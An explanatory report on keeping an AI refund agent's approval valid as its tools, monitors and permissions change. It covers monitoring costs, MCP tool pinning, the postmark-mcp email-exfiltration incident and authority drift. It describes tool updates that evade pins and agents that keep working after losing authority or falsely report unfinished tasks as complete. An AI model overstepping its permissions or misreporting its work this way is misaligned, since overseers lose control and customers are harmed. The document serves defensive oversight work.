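The shop now has results of different kinds and ages, and some may be missing. Nath and colleagues offer a careful way to combine them. Their framework lists the network requirements of each version of a program, such as "the server's name leads to a reachable address", and marks each requirement as mandatory or optional. Each requirement then gets one of four evidence statuses from tests on a separate network:

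- **Demonstrated** means that every test passed and the tests covered enough of the possible settings.
- **Partially supported** means that at least one test passed and none failed, but the tests covered too few settings.
- **Unsupported** means that nobody has tested the requirement.
- **Contradicted** means that at least one test failed.

The framework then compares the mandatory requirements with a record of the factory's current settings. The verdict is "ready" if the settings meet every requirement and each requirement has at least partial support. It is "not ready" if the settings violate any requirement. It is "undecidable" if they violate none but at least one requirement has no evidence. When two records of the same setting disagree, the framework treats the requirement as unsupported, so an outdated record doesn't produce a false "ready".

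These rules don't cover the case where a requirement failed a test but the factory's settings appear to meet it. A factory that adopts the rules should count that case as "not ready".

Nath and colleagues explain the framework with three programs on one factory network: a database of measurements, a control-room program and an analytics service. The control-room program is not ready because a rule blocks a connection it needs. The verdict on the analytics service is undecidable because the test network lacked the certificates the factory uses to establish trust. After repairs, all three programs go into use. Later, the analytics service opens a connection to a cloud address that is not on its list of requirements. The framework suspends the service's authorisations until someone registers an updated list.

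The service lost its authorisations because its behaviour no longer matched the description that people had tested, even though it had not broken down or failed a test. The refund agent would be in the same position if it called a fifth tool. But the factory case is only an illustration, and the paper reports no trial. The paper's requirements cover addresses, clocks, certificates and connections, not the quality of an agent's decisions.

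Several parts carry over to agents. The shop can attach its evidence to an exact version, keep untested conditions separate from failed ones, and suspend an approval when the agent does something outside its description. The definition of "contradicted" has to change, though. One failed test is a good reason to reject a network connection, but even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time will eventually fail. Testers can also list the settings of a connection, but not every sentence a customer might write.

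For a condition such as "at least 95% of refunds are right", the shop can define the statuses by what the results support at 95% confidence. If the agent succeeds in all 59 of 59 independent trials, the condition is demonstrated. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it is only partially supported, because the agent could still be failing up to 14% of the time. Seven failures in 60 trials contradict it. For a condition that allows no failures, such as never paying a stranger's card, one failure is still enough to contradict it.

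"Not ready" and "undecidable" verdicts require different responses. If the agent refuses valid claims, someone has to repair it. If the grader has been down for three days and its last results have expired, the agent may be fine, and the shop needs new results first. An undecidable verdict should have a deadline as well, or the agent could run for months without current evidence.

Levy and Berger built a prototype that makes such judgements from a description of an agent, its configuration, sample tasks and any records of its work. The prototype is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions. The table lists the six problems in their trial.

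| Problem | The prototype's view of the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A required document is unavailable | Confirmed | Not ready |
| An expected output field is missing | Confirmed | Not ready |
| A tool error appears in the record | Confirmed | Not ready |
| The agent has no valid owner | Confirmed | Not ready |
| Nobody can verify that a source is current | Unknown | **Readiness unknown** |
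| The private configuration is closed to inspection | Not verifiable from outside | **No claim**, with a list of the missing evidence |

All six findings matched what Levy and Berger expected. Each had to name the right class of failure, separate confirmed facts from unknowns, make no claims about hidden settings and propose a repair the owner or an administrator could carry out. The last two cases are the most useful, because a language model could easily have guessed in them. But every scenario contained a problem, so the trial could not measure how often the prototype would reject a healthy agent. The prototype also runs only when someone starts it or connects it to a scheduler, and changes to its own model could affect its verdicts.

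### What monitoring costs

In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen wrote that real-time checks on a model's output can raise the cost of running it by over 20%. That figure comes from the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with dangerous weapons. They also report that Anthropic has cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1% in the newest version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar reduction, from 23.7% to roughly 1%, and reports that wrongful refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%.

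Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how they reduced the compute needed for filtering. They first replaced the old filters with one that reads each answer together with its question. This filter was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute. They then had a smaller model screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a stronger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added probes, small calculations on numbers the main model already produces while it writes. The complete system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the first step's filter. Increasing the old filters' 23.7% by half and dividing by 40 gives about 0.9%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate.

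The 1% is Anthropic's own figure, and the refund agent's owner can't assume it applies to their agent. The classifiers look for dangerous content, and a polite email about a wrong refund contains none. The probes also need access to the model's internals, which a customer renting the model doesn't have. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. The company says this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

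A company can still grade in two stages with rented models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first step that needed little computation rejected most of the picture. At Li's prices, a cheap grader costs one eighth as much as a strong one, so using the cheap grader on every task and the strong one on 10% of them would cost 22.5% as much as using the strong one on every task.

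This approach saves on grading, but as *Exstill* (2026) points out, the strong model checks only what the cheap one flags, so it can't catch what the cheap one misses. Li's method avoids this by also giving the strong grader a random share of the work. The recommended version, including rescoring the fixed items, cost about 64% as much as using the strong grader for everything. It found 41 of 60 declines in answer quality and 56 of 60 in summary quality. Another version cost 21% as much as full strong grading but missed most declines.

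Even full grading may be cheap for short tasks. The price depends on how much text the grader reads and writes, and on the model used. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that prices per token differ about tenfold between classes of model. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), about 211,000 judgements by three open models cost roughly $288 at September 2026 cloud prices. Each judgement averaged about 7,550 input tokens and cost about 0.14 cents, a rate at which the shop could grade all 2,000 daily tasks for less than $3.

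The shop could save more by having the grader read only the agent's last message. In *MCAIR* (2026), this took about 1,160 tokens per task, compared with about 5,000 for the whole record. But the last message might confirm a $48 refund without showing that it went to the wrong card, and the grader would miss the error. Each judgement also took one to three seconds, so customers would have to wait if the grader had to approve a refund before the agent paid it.

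Replaying tasks costs more when each one takes the agent many steps. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), one run of a test with more than 300 computer tasks can cost thousands of dollars per model. Even at $1,000 a run, nightly tests would cost $365,000 a year. The refund agent's tasks are much shorter, but a team with a complex agent may have to replay a small selection every night and the full set only after a change.

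Human review is likely to be the largest expense for the refund agent. If a reviewer needs three minutes to check the order, the policy and the payment, reviewing 100 tasks a day takes five hours, and the grader's 175 daily flags would take almost nine more.

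## When the agent's tools change

The company that owns the refund agent's payment tool can change it at any time. If the company only rewords an error message, most of the shop's test results still apply. But if it lets the tool send refunds to a different card, the shop has no evidence about the most dangerous thing its agent can now do. The shop has to find out what kind of change the company made before it retests anything.

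### The kinds of change

A tool's definition is what its owner publishes about it, mainly its name, description and accepted inputs. The first four changes in the table appear in the definitions, but the other two may not.

| Change | Example for the refund agent | How the shop can detect it | Evidence that no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent gains an export of customer records | Compare the list of tools with the certified list | Results of any task in which the agent might now choose the new tool |
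| Removed tool | The policy search disappears | The same comparison, or failed calls | Results of every case that used the tool |
| New description | "Refunds an order" becomes "Refunds or cancels an order" | Digest of the description | Results that depend on when the agent picks the tool |
| New inputs or outputs | The refund tool accepts another card | Digest of the inputs and outputs | Results of cases that use the tool, and rules written for the old inputs |
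| New owner | Another company buys the payment service | Contract notices, the package's publisher, the server's address | The security review of the old owner; test results stand until the tool itself changes |
| New behaviour behind the same definition | Refunds arrive as store credit | Run the tool, or compare the package's digest if the shop runs it itself | **Results of every case that uses the tool** |

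Ameur and colleagues measured how often tool definitions change by comparing successive releases of 39 public MCP server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The owners added 907 tools and changed the accepted inputs of existing tools 1,197 times. In 580 of those changes, every old request still worked, but in 412 of the 580, the tool also accepted inputs it would previously have refused.

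Much of this new freedom is harmless, such as choosing how many results to return. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the compatible changes were more serious, because the new input could control what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs a command. For example, a Firecrawl tool gained an input for a web address, and a GitLab tool gained one for the target project. Most of the serious changes came from two packages, so the study does not establish how common such changes are in general.

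Removing an input can also widen what a tool does. If the refund tool drops its "maximum amount" input, the payment company's server decides the maximum. An earlier version of the checking rule by Ameur and colleagues missed this. In a trial with 600 artificial changes, it let through 27 of the 330 that widened a tool, and 24 of those 27 involved a removed input. They have since corrected the rule.

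### How the Model Context Protocol announces changes

The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. Under the July version, the client, which is the program that connects an agent to its tools, learns of a change as follows:

1. The server declares that it can announce changes to its list of tools.
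2. The client opens a subscription and requests these announcements. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send any that the client has not requested.
3. When the list changes, the server sends a notice.
4. The client requests the list again and receives the current definitions.

The notice does not identify the tool that changed or describe the change, so the client has to keep the old list and compare it with the new one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) only recommends the notice ("should"), which means a server can follow the specification without sending one. A tool's definition has no field for a version number or a digest. The notice covers the list of tools, so it does not apply when an owner changes only the code behind a tool.

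A client can also miss a notice. If it loses its connection to a server on the same computer, it has to subscribe again. The July version dropped redelivery of missed messages over web connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). A client that reconnects should therefore fetch the whole tool list again.

The notice has no effect unless a program acts on it. Ameur and colleagues tested the official Python and TypeScript kits for building clients by widening a tool in the middle of a session. Both kits pass the notice only to code that the client's developer has written to handle it. After the change, both sent a request that only the new definition allowed.

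Every tool list comes with a period, such as five minutes, during which the client may treat it as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this a hint, because the owner can change the tools sooner. A client may also keep using an old list if it can't fetch a new one. Long lists arrive in pages, and if the tools change between pages, the combined list may contain gaps or duplicates.

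The list can also depend on the client's credentials. A developer at the shop who checks the list with a personal account might see four tools while the refund agent gets five. The shop should fetch the list with the agent's credentials, both on a schedule and after each notice.

### Pinning a tool by its digest

To pin a tool, the shop calculates a digest of the tool's definition when it approves the tool, and blocks the agent from using it whenever the current digest differs. The program that calculates the digest has to put the fields in a fixed order and ignore differences in spacing, or the same definition could produce two digests.

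A pin on a tool's definition protects only the fields it covers. Ameur and colleagues found that mcp-scan, a security scanner, calculated a digest of the description alone and gave no warning when a tool began accepting new inputs. The code editor VS Code ties each approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid even if the rest of the definition changes. Even a pin on the whole definition usually leaves out the tool's output, because most definitions don't describe it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 234 of the 1,856 tools it examined (13%) declare what they return.

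A strict pin also creates work. Ameur and colleagues calculated how many approvals different rules would have required for existing tools in the 39 packages they studied. Each rule would also have required approval for all 907 new tools.

| When a person has to approve the change | Approvals needed | Changes that go through without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
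| The inputs change | 1,197 | The same, and new descriptions |
| The tool may accept something new | 645 | The same, and most changes that only narrow the inputs |
| Old requests stop working | 617 | New behaviour, new descriptions and **the 412 changes that widened a tool without breaking old requests** |

Ameur and colleagues propose the third rule, which needs only 28 more approvals than the fourth and stops all 412 changes. Web browsers apply a similar idea when they disable an extension whose update requires a new permission. But the researchers warn that even 645 requests in 21 months could lead people to approve without reading, and they did not test the rule with real users.

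Of the 2,004 changes, 807 affected only a description or title. A new description can change how an agent works, but a manager can learn little from reading 807 rewordings. It makes more sense for a program to rerun stored cases after such a change and involve a person only if the results differ.

Tool owners could do part of this work. One proposal would require MCP servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document from a project that already pins tools this way, listed the proposal as still open on 1 May, and the July definition has no such field. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that owners sign each version of a definition and that users approve every new version. The signature would prove who published the definition but not that the new version was safe, and a dishonest owner could change the tool's code without issuing a new version of the definition.

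### An approved tool that turned harmful

The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that version 1.0.16 secretly copied every email to an outside address. The 15 earlier versions had worked as described, so an organisation that reviewed any of them would have had good reason to approve the package.

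The harmful change was one line of code inside the tool. An agent would have sent the same kind of request as before, and the email would still have reached the customer. Pinning the tool's definition would not have caught the change. Pinning the package would have kept the old version in place until someone approved the new one, but that person would still have had to find the line. The shop could also send test emails and check every recipient the email service records, including hidden ones.

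Owners can change a tool's behaviour in several other ways. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists redirecting the tool to another server, updating a component to a malicious version, and making a series of small changes that each look harmless. The change need not be malicious. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that a description that was accurate when written can go out of date when the code changes.

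In a staged demonstration, Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's behaviour without changing its definition, and the change got past every rule they tried, including a full pin. For a tool on someone else's server, the only remaining check is the test refunds described earlier, and a dishonest owner could make the tool behave well for a test account. This is a reason for the shop to prefer tools it can install and run itself when they handle sensitive data.

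### Why a new tool can change old work

A new tool can affect tasks that do not need it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model uses each tool's name and description to decide which tool to call and when. A typical client therefore includes the tool definitions in the model's input. StackOne, which sells tool connections for agents, estimates that the definitions for the 94 tools on GitHub's server add about 17,600 tokens to every turn, or roughly 187 per tool.

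Suppose the refund agent's new export tool has the description "Finds everything the shop knows about a customer, including past orders." When a customer writes about a late parcel, the agent may use the export tool to find the order, though the order lookup would have been enough. The customer gets the right refund, so a test that checks only the amount passes, even though the agent has read the customer's full record.

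Liu and colleagues measured these effects in the simulated updates described at the start. They gave agents 201 tasks, averaging about 26 tools each, and had a language model score the results from 1 to 10. For three leading models, they estimated how each kind of change affected the score on the same task.

| Change | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tool added | **−0.96** |
| Tools reworked to operate together | −0.90 |
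| Tool description changed | **−0.81** |
| Tool removed | −0.13 |
| Unneeded inputs removed | +0.08 |
| Tool replaced | +0.10 |

Errors in planning the work and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, but the agents did not choose unsuitable tools or send malformed requests much more often than before. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city and found all of them. After the tool's description was updated to mention that another tool could supply station codes, the agent looked up the codes, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. Both tools worked, but its score fell to 5.

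These figures may exaggerate the harm that updates do. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that agents could complete there, so almost any other version could look worse. Their test on 50 real historical versions also suggests that the harm is exaggerated, because GPT-5.4 did better after the real updates, scoring 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones. The test supports only the claim that agents get different results when their tools differ, although Liu and colleagues present it as confirmation that updates cause a decline.

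The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an agent goes from four tools to five, but it does give the shop a reason to admit new tools one at a time. A client that accepts every tool on a server may add many at once. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the median server offered 8 tools, one in twenty offered about 46 or more, and the largest offered 300.

### Admitting the customer-record export

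Suppose the shop wants the export tool because customers sometimes ask for a copy of their own data. It can admit the tool in seven steps:

1. **Detect.** The scheduled comparison finds a fifth tool on the agent's list.
2. **Classify.** The tool is new, and it reads personal data about every customer.
3. **Withhold.** The client removes the tool from the list that the model receives and refuses any call to it. The agent carries on with its four certified tools.
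4. **Test.** On a copy of the customer database, the shop checks what the tool returns, and then how the agent uses it with each of the other tools.
5. **Rerun old cases.** The shop compares the refunds with the expected answers, and also checks which tools the agent called.
6. **Approve.** The agent's owner approves a new certified configuration, which includes the new definition's digest and the records that the tool's credential can reach.
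7. **Enable.** The client offers the tool in a small share of conversations before making it available in all of them.

Withholding is harder when an existing tool changes. The shop can keep the old version if it runs the tool itself, but the old version may be gone if the tool runs on the payment company's server. If old requests still work, the client can keep checking the agent's requests against the old definition and refuse any that use a new input. Ameur and colleagues built a stricter program, which hides a widened tool from the model and refuses every call to it until the new version is approved. If old requests no longer work, the shop has to send refunds to staff until it has tested the new version.

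An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tools. Adding the export raises the refund agent's pairs from 6 to 10, and each of the four new pairs combines the export with an existing tool.

| New pair | What could go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup and export | A customer gives someone else's order number and receives that person's record | Requests with other people's order numbers |
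| Policy search and export | The agent misreads the privacy rules and exports too much | Requests that the rules allow only in part |
| Refund and export | The agent finds another card in the record and pays it | Refund requests from customers with several cards |
| Export and email | **The agent sends customer records to an outsider** | Messages that try to make the agent send out records |

The last pair matters most because it could let one successful fraudster obtain the whole customer database in an email that the shop could not recall. Before the change, the agent could email people but could read only one order at a time. The export tool can read every record, but it can't send them to anyone without the email tool.

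Testing alone can't show that this pair is safe enough. If the agent resists all 299 attempts in a test, it may still fail on up to 1% of similar attempts. With two real attempts a day, that could mean an average of one leak every 50 days. The shop should instead break the connection between the two tools. For example, the export tool could export only the signed-in customer's record and save the file to that customer's account. The model would then never receive the record, so it couldn't email it.

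### Full or selective retesting

The shop also has to decide how many old cases to rerun. Suppose it has 300, with 60 for each of five kinds of request, and the agent normally fails 2% of them. A full rerun would produce about six failures even if the change did no harm, and staff would need around 20 minutes to read those failures. The fees for running the model are likely to be small for tasks this short.

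Tools can change often enough to make full reruns expensive for some teams. In the period that Ameur and colleagues studied, the owners of 45 packages published 1,856 releases, or about two a month for each package. If the refund agent's four tools changed that often, the shop would have eight full reruns a month. These would total 2,400 cases, slightly more than the agent handles in one day of live work, so the shop can afford to rerun everything. A team whose agent works for hours on each task might pay $1,000 a run, or $8,000 a month, and would have a good reason to rerun only selected cases.

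Rerunning only the test cases in which the agent previously called the changed tool works fairly well when an owner removes a tool or changes its inputs. It fails for a new tool, because no earlier case used it. It can also fail when a tool's description changes, because the new description may lead the agent to choose that tool in tasks where it used to choose another.

A random sample avoids this problem but often misses small changes. As with the canary release described earlier, even a sample of 300 cases would reveal a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% only about half the time. If the shop runs 60 cases and investigates when four or more fail, it will catch such a rise only about 22% of the time. A sample is better at catching a fault concentrated in one type of case. If the agent starts to refuse a quarter of lost-parcel claims, a sample with 12 such claims has a 97% chance of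 including at least one refusal.

| Approach | Cases to run | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 300 | **Has no cases written for the new tool** |
| Cases that used the changed tool | 0 for a new tool, up to 300 for another | Tasks that the change affects indirectly |
| 12 random cases of each kind | 60 | Small changes and rare requests |

The shop can combine the approaches by running the cases that used the tool and a random sample of each kind of case. If any result looks worse, it can then run all 300. Nath and colleagues use a similar rule for factory networks, but they have not tested how many faults the rule misses. Their requirements are also easier to separate than an agent's decisions, because a firewall rule affects the connections it names, while a new sentence in a tool's description may affect any task.

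They also check each repair against every other program on the same network before authorising it. The shop needs the same precaution if its refund agent shares the payment tool with another agent, such as one that handles subscriptions. A repair that restores the refund agent's results could break the other agent's work, and testing the refund agent on its 300 cases would not reveal the problem.

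## When the agent's permissions change

An administrator needs only a minute to raise the refund agent's limit from $50 to $500. The agent keeps the model, instructions and tools that the shop certified, but one mistake can now cost ten times as much. The change widens the agent's effective permissions, and the agent's team may not hear about it.

### Where effective permissions come from

The refund agent can get permissions from four sources, usually under the control of different people.

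| Source | What it gives the refund agent | How it can widen with no edit to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool's credential | Whatever the payment company accepts from that credential | The company adds a function that the same credential can use |
| A service account shared with other programs | The rights of every group the account belongs to | **Another team adds a right that its own program needs** |
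| The person the agent acts for | Some or all of that person's rights | A manager with wider rights starts using the agent |
| Other agents it can call | Anything those agents will do on request | The warehouse agent gains the right to send replacements |

Credentials often allow more than the task needs. Many tools use an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to a service. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that anyone who holds a key can use it, and that keys give broad access to the service. Newer credentials can be narrower, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary permission such as "send email" doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

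A shared account can give the agent rights that nobody intended it to have. If the refund and subscription agents share an account, and the subscription team adds the right to change customers' bank details, the refund agent immediately gets that right too. The logs may show only the account's name, so the shop can't tell which agent used it.

When an agent acts for a person, what it can do depends on how the system combines their rights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends credentials that name both the agent and the person, and systems that check the rights of both. If an agent may refund up to $50 and a manager up to $1,000, a payment system that checks both limits will let the agent refund only $50 on the manager's behalf. The agent could refund $1,000 if the system accepted the manager's credential alone. The coalition is a project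 of the standards body OASIS, and most of the guidance's contributors work for technology and security companies.

This separation is hard to maintain when an agent works partly for itself and partly for users. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, the foundation found in its 2025 white paper that current models cannot track agents that switch between the two.

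Agents can also use each other's permissions. The refund agent may not be allowed to send a replacement, but it can ask the warehouse agent to send one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language models are generally not trained to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so the warehouse agent may treat the request as legitimate. Under the coalition's guidance, a passed-on permission must not exceed what the first party could do. To apply that rule, the warehouse system has to identify the refund agent as the source of the request.

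### Finding a wider permission

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authority drift" for permissions that become broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than what people granted at the start of a task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 44 of 695 incidents as cases in which permissions given for one purpose spread into other activities. In 28 of the 44, agents carried earlier access into later work. This collection of incidents shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but it can't show how often it happens to agents in general.

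An operator can detect a change in an agent's permissions by comparing the agent's actions with the record of its approvals. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* proposes keeping a list of the kinds of tool and action an agent has used under each grant of authority. If the agent writes or shares data for the first time, and nobody has recorded a wider grant, the operator has reason to investigate. The method doesn't require access to the content of messages. But it can detect a new permission only after the agent has used it, and it can't distinguish a $480 refund from a $48 one unless the list also includes amounts.

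To find a new permission before the agent uses it, the shop can read the account's settings every night and attempt an action that should fail. If the agent's refund limit is supposed to be $50, a program can use the agent's credential to request a $51 refund to a test account. If the payment system pays it, the limit has risen, even if the settings page still shows $50.

The payment system's logs are better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account, because the agent doesn't write them. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes this argument in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and criticises US government guidance from October 2026 for omitting identities and access tokens from its list of things to monitor. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument applies to any agent that acts through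 other people's systems.

### What the $500 limit does to the losses

Suppose the agent pays 400 refunds a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. The average wrong refund is $40 under the old limit and $300 under the new one.

| | Limit of $50 | Limit of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a day | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong refunds a day | 2 | 2 |
| Success rate | **99.5%** | **99.5%** |
| Average wrong refund | $40 | $300 |
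| Average loss a day | **$80** | **$600** |
| Loss if all 2,000 daily tasks ended in a full refund | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

A dashboard that shows only the success rate would look the same before and after the change, although the shop now loses $520 more each day. To bring the average loss back to $80 a day, the agent could make only about one mistake every four days, a success rate of about 99.93%. At 95% confidence, the shop would need almost 4,500 trials without a mistake to support that rate, compared with 598 for 99.5%.

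The shop therefore needs a limit on losses, such as "wrong refunds cost at most $200 a day on average". It should still require a minimum success rate, because an agent that made 20 mistakes a day, at $4 each, would cost the shop only $80 but annoy 20 customers. Wrongly refused claims also cost the shop nothing on the day, so a count of overpayments would not include them. The shop can set both requirements before testing, as READY does with its required success rate.

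Losses are harder to measure than success rates because a few large mistakes make up most of the total. If the agent makes an average of two independent mistakes a day, it would make none on about one day in seven and might lose the shop $1,500 on another. The shop should average the loss over several weeks and have staff check a larger share of the expensive refunds, weighting the results to correct for the uneven sample.

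The table is also only right if the agent makes mistakes as rarely as before, which nobody has tested. Under the old limit, claims for more than $50 went to staff, so the agent has no record of handling refunds for expensive coats or laptops. These claims may be more complicated, and a limit of $500 gives fraudsters more reason to make false claims. If the agent got 2% of its refunds wrong at the new average amount, the shop would lose $2,400 a day.

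### When permissions narrow

Losing a permission can make an agent do its remaining work worse. Suppose the order-lookup token expires on Friday evening. The agent can no longer see orders, but it can still pay refunds. It might ask customers what they paid and when the parcel arrived, then refund them without checking their answers. Customers would still get quick answers, and the only sign of the problem would be a failed lookup in each trace.

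Some systems leave out records that an account isn't allowed to see, without returning an error. If an administrator restricts the refund agent to orders from the past 30 days, a customer with three late parcels, one from an older order, may get refunds for only two and a message that the agent has dealt with everything. If 5% of the agent's 2,000 daily tasks involved older orders, up to 100 customers a day could get an incomplete or wrong answer.

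Surapani and colleagues note that a token can also expire mid-task and force a new authorisation that doesn't recover the original purpose. If the refund agent has paid a customer but can't send the email, a program that restarts the whole task may pay again. In TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, the chief technology officer of the software company Diagrid recommends saving progress after each important step. The payment system should also refuse a second refund for the same claim, since the saved record could be missing or wrong.

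People sometimes withdraw a permission while the agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that the withdrawal must interrupt a long-running task, so checking permissions only when the task begins isn't enough. In the trial described earlier, agents often kept working after losing their authority, which is why the payment system has to check the permission at the moment of payment.

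Withdrawing a permission may also fail to remove the access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, that keeps an agent available as long as one independent chain of permissions to it remains valid. That prevents one team's withdrawal from cutting off everyone else, but a shop that wants to end all access has to find every chain. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent started by another agent loses its permissions soon after the first one stops. Only 72 of the 435 works that paper surveys deal with authority, so the shop won't find much evidence on how well such methods work.

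The shop can see how its agent handles narrower permissions by removing one permission at a time on the test system and running its stored cases. The agent passes if it hands the task to staff whenever it lacks something it needs. It fails if it guesses, pays without checking or tells the customer that an unfinished task is complete.

### Reviews, event signals and short-lived credentials

Organisations have three main ways to keep permissions in line with what people approved.

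In an access review, people go through an agent's permissions on a fixed schedule and remove those it no longer needs. According to the coalition's guidance, an organisation should be able to tell from its logs which agents were active in a given period, what permissions each one had, on whose behalf it acted, and which policy justified each action. Reviewers can find that a permission has become pointless even though nothing has changed, but the process is slow. With a review every 90 days, the shop would take 45 days on average to find the $500 limit and would lose an extra $23,400. A nightly automated check of the limit would reduce the average wait to half a day and the extra loss to $260.

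Event signals can be faster than waiting for an access token to expire. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one system can send another when a session is revoked or when a credential, a risk level or the information inside a token, such as the holder's role, changes. If an administrator changes the refund agent's role, the company's login system can report the new role to the payment system, which can then reduce the agent's access. The OpenID Foundation has approved CAEP as a final specification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*.

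CAEP works only if one system sends the messages and another acts on them. A refund limit stored in the payment company's own settings isn't part of the agent's token, so an administrator could raise it without triggering a CAEP message. Suppliers may also support only part of the standard. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in whether a device meets security rules, but none for changed roles. The shop would have to ask each supplier which messages it sends and what it does when it receives one.

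With short-lived credentials, the agent has no standing permission to pay anyone. It requests a credential from an issuing program for each refund. The issuer checks the customer, the order and the amount, then issues a credential that is valid for five minutes and allows a single refund of up to $48 on that order. The coalition recommends that permissions passed from one party to another last seconds to minutes. If an administrator raises the payment system's limit to $500 but the issuer's limit stays at $50, the agent still can't refund more than $50.

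The protection then depends on the issuer's rules. If somebody raises the limit in those rules, every new credential includes the wider permission, even if it expires quickly. If the issuer goes down, all refunds stop. The issuer can ask a person to approve each request, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

| | Access review | Event signal | Credential for each task |
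|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | People compare permissions with needs | One system reports a change to another | An issuer grants what one task needs |
| When it deals with the $500 limit | After 45 days on average, if quarterly | Within minutes, **if the payment system reports the change** | At once, **if the issuer still stops at $50** |
| Best use | Permissions that nobody needs any more | Withdrawn access and stolen credentials | Payments and other risky actions |
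| Main weakness | Slow, and reviewers may approve out of habit | Silent about changes outside the standard | Wrong rules at the issuer affect every task |

No single method covers every change. For the refund agent, issuing a separate credential for each payment would limit the damage, checking the settings every night would catch changes that no system reports, and reviewing permissions every quarter would remove unnecessary ones. NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published in October 2026, also call for minimal, temporary and revocable access. But Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, according to NIST, current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten.

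### Why the old approval does not cover the new limit

Suppose the customer-service manager read the test results and allowed the agent to issue refunds of up to $50. After three good months, an administrator raises the limit to $500. The agent's record is evidence, but it contains no refund above $50. The manager also accepted the risk on the understanding that one mistake could cost no more than $50, and may not have the authority to approve payments of $500. Being able to change the setting doesn't give the administrator the authority to decide what work the agent may do.

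Authority continuity also requires the approval to come after the evidence. If the manager approves the $500 limit on Monday and the tests finish on Thursday, the approval can't be based on the results. Azarang found no framework that makes this order a condition of release, so the shop has to compare the two dates itself.

A manager should write down the pass mark on Monday, before the tests, and sign the approval on Thursday, after seeing the results. Even if the agent meets the mark, the tests may reveal something that the mark didn't cover. For example, the agent might have reached 99.5% by refusing every complicated claim.

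### Which changes can take effect at once

A change to an agent's permissions counts as a reduction only if it lets the agent do nothing new. Most reductions can take effect immediately. Any other change should wait for requalification, in which the shop gathers new evidence and decides again. Surapani and colleagues likewise recommend a new approval or a narrower scope when an agent gains access to email, files or payments, even if its code hasn't changed.

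| Change | When it may take effect |
|---|---|
| A lower refund limit or access to fewer records | At once, followed by a rerun of the cases it affects |
| Loss of a permission that a safeguard needs | At once, **but together with the action that the safeguard protects** |
| A new credential with identical permissions | At once |
| Return of a certified permission after an accidental loss | At once, if the rest of the certified configuration still matches |
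| A higher limit, more records or a new kind of action | **After requalification** |
| One permission exchanged for another | After requalification |
| Extra permissions in an emergency | Only if a person approves each action, and with an end date |

The second row is the main exception among reductions. If the refund agent loses access to orders, it can no longer check a claim before paying it. The shop should suspend the agent's right to pay at the same time, or the reduction could increase losses. For tasks already in progress, the coalition's guidance permits a short grace period but favours rapid withdrawal when the risk is high.

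Some small additions to an agent's permissions don't justify a full round of tests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine work where little is at stake and people can easily reverse the result. Access to the courier's public delivery times would qualify, though the shop should still run a sample of its stored cases. Access to customer records would not, because nobody can recall an email after the agent sends it.

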